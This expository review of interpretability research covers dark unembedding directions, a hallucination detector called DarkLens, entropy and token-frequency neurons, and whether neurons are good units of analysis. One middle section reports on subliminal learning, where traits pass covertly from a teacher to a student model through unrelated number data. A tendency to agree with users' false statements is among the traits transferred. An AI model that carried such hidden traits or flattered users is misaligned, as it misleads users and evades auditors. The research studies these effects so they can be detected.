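A swap of this size might simply damage the model, so as a control Kuleshova and colleagues swapped directions from the middle of the range of singular values. They chose the number of directions so that the loss on Wikipedia text rose by the same amount as in the dark swap, to within 0.01. In several cases they needed far more directions than the 205 dark ones, such as 883 for Llama's layers 20 to 23.

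In Qwen, dark swaps that started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced copying accuracy to nearly zero, while the control left most of it intact. Llama lost less accuracy, but still more than it did with the control. In most cases, loss on four collections of ordinary text stayed below that of a much smaller model from the same family. The exceptions were mainly swaps in the first or last four layers, which the main experiments leave out. In the last layers, the dark part is so long that changing it alters the logits directly.

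Cancedda made almost the same swap and found no special effect, but the two experiments measured different things. Cancedda measured average loss on prompts of about 33 tokens, which offer little to copy. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that average loss hardly changed, and a model can lose the ability to copy a long sequence without doing much worse on ordinary text. The models also differ, so Llama 2 may use its dark subspace less.

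Kuleshova and colleagues then tested whether the effect extends to natural questions. They used two datasets, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, in which a passage contradicts what the model has learned. For example, one passage states that Gyanendra of Nepal played Crocodile Dundee, although the actor was Paul Hogan. They counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the answer it had learned. For comparison, they asked yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities without a passage, and counted how often the true answer was more likely. Because these texts differ in length, they shuffled the dark parts between positions within each text instead of exchanging them between texts.

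For layers 20 to 23, the table shows the share of examples in which the model preferred the passage's answer (NQ-Swap and ConflictQA) or the true answer (the other three).

| Test | Qwen3-8B, unaltered | Control | Dark | Llama 3.1 8B, unaltered | Control | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
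| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen, the dark shuffle removed most of the preference for the passage and left factual recall almost unchanged, while the control shuffle did nearly the opposite. Both shuffles raised the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling far fewer directions still had a clear effect, and 64 were enough to lower the NQ-Swap result to 0.63.

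The effect is much milder in Llama. It was strongest in layers 16 to 19, where the preference for the passage fell to 0.54 on NQ-Swap. On ConflictQA, the preference stayed at or above 0.89 in every layer that Kuleshova and colleagues report. The reason the models differ is unknown. Llama's dark subspace has a stronger effect on the logits, so a fixed share of 5% may not pick out equivalent directions in the two models.

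The comparison between context and memory also has a weakness, because the tasks differ in length as well as in the source of the answer. A passage is much longer than a yes-or-no question, and shuffling vectors between positions could do more harm in a long text. The control shuffle has the same problem, but it left most of Qwen's preference for the passage in place.

Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a third answer, a plausible name that was neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. When the shuffle made the passage's answer less likely, the remembered answer and this arbitrary one both became more likely, by almost the same amount. The dark part therefore seems to help the model use the passage, and removing its contribution seems to make plausible answers more likely in general, not specifically the one the model had learned.

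As expected, enlarging the dark part relative to the rest of the vector made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking it made them follow it less often. In Llama, the benefit peaked when the dark part was enlarged by about 20%, then declined. How the dark part helps is still unclear. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that it may influence where attention heads attend, but they haven't traced the components involved.

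### A hallucination detector

From these results, Kuleshova and colleagues built DarkLens, a method for detecting answers that a supplied document doesn't support. It measures what share of a residual vector's length is dark:

$$\text{DMR}(h) = \frac{\|P_{\text{dark}}\,h\|}{\|h\|},$$

where $P_{\text{dark}}$ keeps only the part of $h$ in the dark subspace. A low ratio suggests that the model is making little use of the document. DarkLens combines this with an existing measure of how much the MLP layers change the prediction, which serves as a sign that the model is drawing on memory. Its score for a token is

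$$\alpha \sum_{\ell} \text{PKS}_{\ell} - \beta\,\text{DMR},$$

where $\text{PKS}_{\ell}$ compares the token probabilities one would get by applying the unembedding just before and just after the MLP in layer $\ell$. The average over all tokens is the score for the answer. Everything comes from one ordinary run of the model, while competing methods need the attention patterns, extra runs or a separately trained classifier.

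The researchers tested DarkLens on question answering and summarization with six models of 4 to 13 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsupported answer a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5. DarkLens reached 0.71 to 0.77 on question answering, 0.58 to 0.66 on news summaries and 0.65 to 0.71 on one-sentence summaries. It had the best or joint-best result in most comparisons, but its lead was often smaller than the variation between test runs.

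The choice of directions matters, because detection was close to chance when Kuleshova and colleagues instead measured the share of the vector in the same number of middle or random directions. Llama 3.1 8B again gave the weaker results. On one-sentence summaries, its dark share alone scored 0.61, the memory measure alone scored 0.65, and combining them did not improve on 0.65.

An AUROC around 0.7 means that DarkLens misranks about three pairs in ten, which is too many for it to be the only check on a medical or legal answer. DarkLens also tests only whether an answer follows the document, so if the document is wrong and the model repeats the error, the score will indicate no problem.

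### Sparse features in weak directions

If models keep important information in weak directions, a sparse autoencoder should contain features for it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found such features in Gemma 2 2B while studying dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens even though training pushes an autoencoder to use each feature rarely. When they removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, almost no new dense features appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model, rather than a fault of the training method as many researchers had suspected.

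Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can take either sign. Some pairs track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that start with a particular letter.

To find features in weak directions, the researchers measured how much of each feature's input weight lay in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. In layer 25, the last layer before the final normalization, the share was above 0.2 for only 0.4% of features. Three quarters of these were dense, and those made up 40% of all the dense features in that autoencoder. The usual ways of interpreting a feature revealed little about them. The texts that activated them showed no clear pattern, and the tokens they promoted most were typically under-trained, like the glitch tokens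 described earlier.

Their effect on confidence was easier to measure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the information along one feature's direction at a time and recorded the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Some of the features in weak directions, especially feature 14325, had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones. Together with its opposite, that feature also closely tracked the entropy of the unaltered model's predictions.

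Removing this pair lowered the entropy, so the model became more confident. This would happen if the pair normally raised the normalization scale, like the last component in the four-number example. Removing the pair changed the entropy much less when the scale was frozen. Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow this layer, so the remaining effect came from the weak directions' small direct influence on the logits.

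An attribution graph with frozen scales would miss most of what this pair does. Other features in the same ten directions had almost no effect on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that some of these features may represent attention sinks instead. A direction that the unembedding almost ignores can thus serve several purposes, and we can't tell which from its singular value. Entropy neurons, covered in the next section, are the best-studied components that use such directions to set the model's confidence.

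### Why tokens' logits can't move independently

The strong directions of the unembedding create a different problem, because many tokens have to share them. Suppose a model of width two has three tokens with unembedding rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Whatever vector reaches the unembedding, the logits satisfy

$$z_3 = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2.$$

If the model raises the first logit by 5 and leaves the second unchanged, the third rises by 3, whether or not this helps the prediction.

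Open-1B computes 128,256 logits from 2,048 numbers, so 2,048 suitable logits determine the other 126,208. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the unembedding rows of tokens $a$ and $b$, moving the normalized vector by $\delta\,w_a$ to promote token $a$ changes the logit of token $b$ by $\delta\,w_a \cdot w_b$. At most 2,048 rows can be mutually perpendicular, so some of these products can't be zero. Weak directions tighten the limit because they hardly help to tell tokens apart.

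The bottleneck guarantees that some tokens are tied together, but it doesn't determine which ones or how strongly. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a model can keep most unrelated tokens nearly independent. Finding out whether a particular pair is strongly connected requires measuring it.

### Token entanglement and subliminal learning

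These shared directions are part of an explanation for a result in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which found that a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seem unrelated to it. In the paper's best-known example, a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model.

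Zur, Loftus and colleagues (*It's Owl in the Numbers*, 2025) proposed that the unembedding links "owl" to certain number tokens, such as "087", and called this token entanglement. On their account, a teacher model with a preference for owls gives "owl" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "087" slightly, so "087" appears a little more often in the training data. Training the student to produce "087" more often then raises its probability of "owl" too.

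They found supporting evidence without training a student. Telling Qwen2.5 7B that it loved the number 087 moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers to a question about its favourite animal. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7. The two methods shared several successes and failures. For most animals, the linked numbers were also unusually frequent in the data from a teacher that liked that animal.

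Zur and colleagues also reported that blocking all tokens with a probability below 5% while the teacher writes reduced the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%. Entangled numbers usually have a low probability, so this should have removed most of them. The result suggests that low-probability tokens contribute to the effect but don't account for all of it.

The prompting experiments don't show that the connection lies in the unembedding either, because a number in a prompt passes through the embedding and every layer before it affects the answer. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) compared the unembedding rows of 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. If the rows caused the effect, numbers whose rows resembled an animal's should promote that animal most. The average correlation between row similarity and promotion was only 0.188 in Llama 3.1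 8B and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Velmurugan also copied the residual vector at the answer position from one number prompt into another, halfway through the model. In the larger model, the animal scores then mostly followed the prompt that supplied the vector, so the earlier layers must have already largely determined the answer from the number. In the smaller model, copying the vector at that depth had almost no effect. These experiments only tested prompts, so they don't show what happens when a student is trained.

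Training experiments provide more direct evidence against entanglement as the full explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that students still acquired the trait when trained only on tokens that weren't entangled with it. Transfer depended on the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. It mostly disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues hid these positions from the student, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

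Blank and colleagues offer an alternative explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's residual vectors in a roughly constant direction, much like a steering vector. This shift also changes the numbers the teacher writes, in ways that depend on the model. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those changes by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the change along the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

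This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students acquired a preference more readily when the matching vector could steer the original model, and preferences for the four animals where steering failed did not transfer. The same account explains why the effect is mostly limited to one model, since a different model represents the same preference in another direction.

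The effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction of limited rank for each matrix. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of the text. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

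Nief and colleagues restored most of the effect by switching the corrections on only in the early MLP layers, at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. So in these models the student's trait starts near the input, far from the unembedding. It isn't clear that the same explanation applies to OpenAI's models, which gave Cloud and colleagues their strongest results, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

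There is still good evidence that shared unembedding directions can transmit a preference. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", and trained a student to match all of the teacher's probabilities except the one for that token. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability for "seven" rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. The other probabilities that rose were mainly for tokens with similar unembedding rows, such as "eight", "nine" and "six".

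Madl then edited the row for "seven" so that it was perpendicular to the rows of its closest neighbours. The probability fell below 0.001, while making the row perpendicular to random directions instead changed nothing. The edit might have lowered the probability just by weakening the row, so Madl also left the row alone and hid the neighbours from the student during training. Hiding the 5, 20 and 100 nearest neighbours reduced the probability from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03. Hiding equally common but unrelated tokens had no effect.

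These neighbours are related in meaning, so the experiment doesn't show that arbitrary pairs such as "owl" and "087" are strongly linked, but it shows how entanglement and steering can work together. A single direction learned by the student's layers accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. The layers produce a shift, and the unembedding determines which tokens it promotes.

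The same route had only a small effect with number sequences, which are closer to the original experiments. The student's probability for the teacher's favourite digit rose to 0.017, about 110 times its starting value, and editing the digit's row removed the increase. Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main cause in that setting. A tendency to agree with the user's false statements also passed from teacher to student, at 63% of its original strength. However, the student's layers carried this tendency, and hiding neighbouring tokens didn't stop the transfer.

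## Neurons that set confidence in the last layer

Several language models have neurons in the last MLP layer with very large output weights that seem to favour no token over any other. These neurons can affect only the prediction of the next token, because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so one would expect a neuron that hardly changes the logits to have small weights.

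Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed such neurons while building *VISIT*, a tool that draws the flow of information through GPT-2. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 neurons more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights. But when Katz and Belinkov used the unembedding to convert the weights into token probabilities, the result was closer to uniform than for a typical neuron. They suggested that the neurons add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream, but ran no interventions to test this.

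In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ranked the neurons of a retrained GPT-2 Medium by the size of their weights, expecting those with the largest weights to be important. Most of the top neurons responded to the start of the text. The 15th, neuron 23.945, changed the logits more evenly than any other neuron in the model. The researchers set its activation to a range of values and compared the effects with those of 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Larger values sharply raised the final normalization scale and the entropy of the prediction, but barely changed the rank of the correct token. Neurons like this one are now called entropy neurons.

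### How a neuron can lower confidence without favouring a token

Suppose a model has a residual stream of width three, and its final normalization divides the vector by its length. The logits of its two tokens, A and B, are five times the first and second normalized coordinates, respectively. The third coordinate has no direct effect on either logit.

If the residual vector is $(3, 0, 0)$, its normalized version is $(1, 0, 0)$. The logits are 5 and 0, which gives A a probability of 99.3%. If a neuron then adds 4 to the third coordinate, the vector becomes $(3, 0, 4)$, its length rises to 5, and the normalized vector is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The logits are now 3 and 0, so A still ranks first, but its probability falls to 95.3%. With the scale frozen at 5, removing the neuron's contribution leaves the logits at 3 and 0, so the frozen-scale effect is zero.

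Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to about 1.67 has the same result, because it divides both logits by 5/3. A user normally sets one temperature for a whole text, while a neuron's activation can change at every token.

A model might learn to do this because it can lower the average loss (minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability). If A is correct, the neuron raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.049. If B is correct, it lowers the loss from 5.01 to 3.05. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if A is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

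A neuron can also raise confidence by shortening the vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 22.2882, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction to 23.945, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Raising the activation of 22.2882 lowered the normalization scale and the average entropy. In the example, a neuron that adds −4 to the third coordinate of $(3, 0, 4)$ would bring A's probability back to 99.3%.

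The direction of the effect depends on what the stream already contains. If the vector is $(3, 0, -4)$, adding 4 to the third coordinate shortens it and makes the model more confident. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues found that raising neuron 23.945's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. They took these cases as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than they had described. They also cautioned that forcing a neuron to chosen values doesn't show how the model uses it on ordinary text.

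### Measuring the effect on ordinary text

Stolfo and colleagues set out to answer that second question. They began with GPT-2 Small and looked in its last layer for neurons with large output weights and little influence on the relative sizes of the logits. If $w$ is a neuron's output column and $r_j$ is the unembedding row of token $j$, their measure of influence is

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_j\!\left(\frac{r_j \cdot w}{\|r_j\|\,\|w\|}\right).$$

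The fraction is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output and one token's row, and the variance is across the whole vocabulary. A neuron with low variance shifts all logits by similar amounts, and the softmax largely cancels such a shift. Six neurons stood out, including 11.2378.

The researchers then measured each neuron's full effect and frozen-scale effect on the loss, using 25,600 tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects didn't differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the full effect was much larger, and in some cases the frozen-scale effect was only a small fraction of it.

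To check where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues used the weak directions of the unembedding. If the columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values, the measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w\|}{\|w\|}.$$

The score is 1 for a neuron that writes only to those directions and 0 for one that writes nothing to them. With $k = 12$ in GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, a random direction would score about 0.125. The six neurons wrote almost exclusively to the 12 weak directions.

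The researchers compared $\rho$ with the share of each neuron's effect that passes through the normalization scale, which they define as

$$1 - \frac{\text{frozen-scale effect}}{\text{full effect}}.$$

Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the highest share. This is persuasive because $\rho$ comes from the weights alone, while the share comes from running the model on text. The formula also correctly gives a low share to a neuron with large weights that strongly promotes one token. Such a neuron lengthens the residual vector too, but its frozen-scale effect is large.

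The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, the largest model tested. Ablating last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B on 4,000 tokens revealed a group whose removal changed the entropy noticeably but seldom changed which token ranked first. Llama uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't depend on LayerNorm's centring.

Stolfo and colleagues clipped neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, setting its activation to its average whenever it rose above that. Loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted well and rose, sometimes by a lot, on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron is active at that point and reduces the resulting spike in loss. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B, 31.3228, had the same two effects.

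### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues studied repeated text in more depth. They took 100 tokens from C4 and appended a copy, so that the model could predict the second half by copying from the first. Attention heads called induction heads do this. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and promotes that token again. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy drop sharply in the second half.

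Copying is a good strategy that sometimes fails. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and "Mr." appears again later, the next word is probably "Smith", but it could be another name. A model that copied with complete confidence would incur a large loss whenever a different word followed.

Four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially in the second half, and entropy neurons changed more than almost any others in the last layer. When the researchers clipped neuron 11.2378 to its average activation from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally keeps the model from predicting the repeated text with even more confidence. Entropy is already low in this part of the text, so the drop is small in absolute terms. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 instead raised entropy slightly, so the neurons in the group don't all change entropy in the same direction.

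Text made of two identical halves is unusual, so Stolfo and colleagues also collected 1,000 passages from C4 in which a run of six tokens occurs twice. Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it in these passages lowered entropy by at most 20%. A second neuron, 11.2870, also raised entropy. It is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat, when there is still little evidence that the repeat will continue.

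The researchers then tested whether induction heads control these neurons. They switched off a head by making it attend only to the first token of the text. Switching off head 1 in layer 5 lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Two other induction heads had little influence on their own, but switching off all three lowered the activation close to its level in the first half. Switching off other heads in layers 5 and 6 made almost no difference.

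An induction head could influence neuron 11.2378 through the token the head copies or through a more general signal that the text is repeating. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average over the second halves of many sequences. This removes information about which token to copy but keeps whatever the head adds during every repeat. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of it comes from the general signal.

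That sign isn't enough by itself, because adding the same average output in the first half barely activated the neurons. It also reaches five of the six neurons indirectly. The induction heads contributed modestly, and often negatively, to these neurons' input, while the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and a late attention head contributed strongly. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that these later components combine evidence of repetition from several heads, though they didn't trace the whole path. Pruning an attribution graph with a frozen scale would probably remove both the neuron and the whole path to it.

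### Token frequency neurons

A model with no useful evidence about the next token can fall back on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues examined this in Pythia 410M, where they could count token frequencies because the training text is public. They found that predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies. They then looked for neurons that move predictions towards or away from those frequencies by changing the logits themselves.

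If $f_j$ is the frequency of token $j$, the direction they used has one entry per token,

$$v_j = \ln f_j - \text{mean}(\ln f).$$

Common tokens have positive entries and rare ones negative entries. Adding $\alpha v$ to the logits changes the probabilities from $p_j$ to

$$p_j(\alpha) = \frac{p_j f_j^{\alpha}}{\sum_i p_i f_i^{\alpha}}.$$

For example, if one token is 10,000 times as common as another, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.5.

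The test for these neurons resembles the frozen-scale test. Let $z$ be the original logits and $z'$ the logits after setting a neuron to its average. The researchers restored the original amount of the frequency direction,

$$\tilde{z} = z' + \frac{(z - z')\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

and compared the change in loss with and without this correction. If the correction removes most of the change, the neuron acts mainly by making common tokens more or less likely as a group. They called neurons that met this test token frequency neurons.

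They found token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, about 60% of the strongest neurons' effect went through the frequency direction. GPT-2's training text isn't public, so they estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of a similar collection. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons moved predictions relative to the token frequencies more than token frequency neurons did, so token frequency neurons may matter less in that model. Some other neurons had a larger effect after the correction, so their influence through the frequency direction normally offsets part of their other effects.

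When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M activates more strongly, the model's predictions move closer to the token frequencies and become less confident. The neuron's output weights point against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

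A short calculation makes the condition more precise. Measuring the distance from the frequencies to the prediction by KL divergence, as they did, a small step along $v$ changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(f\,\|\,p(\alpha)\big)\Big|_{\alpha=0} = \sum_j p_j v_j - \sum_j f_j v_j.$$

The first sum is the average of $v$ under the model's prediction, and the second is its average over the whole text. When a prediction favours common tokens more than the text does, the rate is positive, and a step against $v$ brings the prediction closer to the frequencies. This has to hold only where neuron 23.417 is active, so the model could balance common and rare tokens correctly overall and still contain a neuron with this sign.

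On repeated text, the same neuron has the opposite effect on confidence. Its activation rises in the second half, and clipping it makes the predictions less certain, raising the loss on tokens the model had predicted well and lowering it on tokens the model had predicted badly. This may be because when the model copies, most of the remaining probability is on common words, so the neuron sharpens the prediction by suppressing them. A label such as "raises entropy" can therefore be right for only some kinds of text, even though the neuron's weights and the tokens it favours stay the same.

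### Neurons for particular tokens also change confidence

Most late neurons that researchers can interpret simply make a related group of tokens more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding and examined the distribution of the resulting logit effects. One neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and leaves nearly all other logits unchanged. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. In both cases, a few effects are extreme and many are close to zero. Some neurons instead divide the whole vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest.

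Neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common from about the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. This pattern held in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights, and largely held in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Suppression neurons can also regulate confidence. A neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues think it responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several promoting and suppressing neurons together give a more reliable estimate than any one of them. Lowering the logits of years reduces the probability of a year without changing the relative probabilities of other tokens, whereas an entropy neuron shrinks the gaps between all logits.

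| | Entropy neuron | Token frequency neuron | Neuron for particular tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change to the logits | Almost none | Follows how common each token is | Large for a related group of tokens |
| Effect on which token ranks first | Rarely changes it | Can change it | Can change it |
| What removes much of the measured effect | Freezing the final scale | Restoring the logits along the frequency direction | Usually neither |
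| Example | 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small | 23.417 in Pythia 410M | The GPT-2 Medium neuron for years |

### A small group whose strength varies

GPT-2 Small's six entropy neurons are a tiny fraction of the 3,072 neurons in its last layer, and their combined influence on ordinary text is probably modest. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium together, average entropy fell by just over 3% (roughly 0.09), while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The larger relative change in entropy supports the mechanism, but its small size also means that most of a model's confidence comes from elsewhere, above all from how strongly its layers promote particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues likewise expect models to have other ways to regulate confidence. The effect of the ablation almost vanishes in versions of the model without LayerNorm, as the next section explains.

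The mechanism's strength varies across models. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passes through the normalization scale. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, the share is only 30% to 40%, so much of these neurons' effect comes from changing the logits directly.

Dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero, may be part of the explanation because it encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had smaller singular values in its unembedding, especially among the last ten or so, so the weak directions that entropy neurons can use were more clearly defined. The comparison covers only the unembedding of one small model, so it doesn't show that dropout produces more entropy neurons.

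Even the large output weights that made these neurons noticeable don't appear in every model. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which examines entropy neurons when a text contradicts what a model has learned, reports that in Llama 3 8B they have smaller output weights than other neurons. The paper therefore selects them by low LogitVar and high $\rho$ alone, which gives 12 neurons in Phi-1.5. A neuron with small output weights can still have a large effect, because its contribution is its activation times its weights, but a search that starts from the largest weights will miss it.

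Developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant by training it further, and the two versions often differ greatly in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons account for the difference. It takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picks the ten of those with the lowest LogitVar. Base and tuned versions of a model shared most of these neurons, with very similar weight statistics, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the gap in confidence.

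The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that further training leaves the neurons' output weights mostly unchanged. Neither weight size nor LogitVar depends on how active a neuron is. Repeated text shows that the same entropy neuron can be much more active in one context than in another, so tuning could change confidence by altering the earlier layers that activate it. Testing this would require comparing activations in the two versions of the model, or clipping the neurons in both and checking whether the gap in entropy narrows.

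### What token probabilities leave out

Entropy is only a rough measure of confidence, as Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge. If a sentence could continue equally well with "big" or "large", a model that splits its probability between them has high entropy even though both words give the sentence the same meaning.

Changing a model's confidence does not necessarily improve its calibration. The main experiments measure the absolute change in loss, which is positive whether a neuron helps or harms. They show that entropy neurons affect the loss and that they act through the normalization scale. The evidence that the neurons help comes from the token-by-token results, where they raise the loss slightly on correct predictions and lower it by more on confident errors. Whether a neuron lowers the loss on average depends on how often the model is wrong when the neuron is active, as with the 2% threshold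 in the example.

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, but they may ask the model how sure it is and get an answer such as "90%". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes this stated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On what it calls a first-order account, the stated confidence is just a readout of those probabilities.

Even if that account is right, entropy neurons in the last layer are unlikely to influence a model's statements about its own certainty, because no attention layer comes after the last MLP to carry its output to later positions. An entropy neuron that is active while the model produces an answer can affect later text only by changing which token the program samples. If the program always picks the most probable token, a neuron that never alters the ranking has no effect on the text. Its influence matters when the program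 samples at random or when someone reads the probabilities directly.

### Whether neurons are the right unit

Researchers who study entropy neurons assume that single neurons are a sensible unit of analysis. For years most interpretability researchers doubted this, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, and the researchers took this as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most behaviour.

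Several publications in late 2026 argue the opposite. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata explains many apparently unrelated jobs as outgrowths of the neuron's first job during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

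In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

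*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

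Critics have questioned both the strength of the evidence and how far it generalizes. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) complicates the result on sparsity with measurements across 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, it found that the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

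The original objection applies less to entropy neurons than to most others. Researchers define them by where they write and confirm them by intervention, so identifying them doesn't depend on finding one theme in the texts that activate them. But the new methods for studying neurons could easily overlook them. Removing the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium barely changed the loss, so a test that tracks only loss could miss their effect. A method that describes a neuron by the concepts it promotes also reveals little when the neuron's output favours no token.

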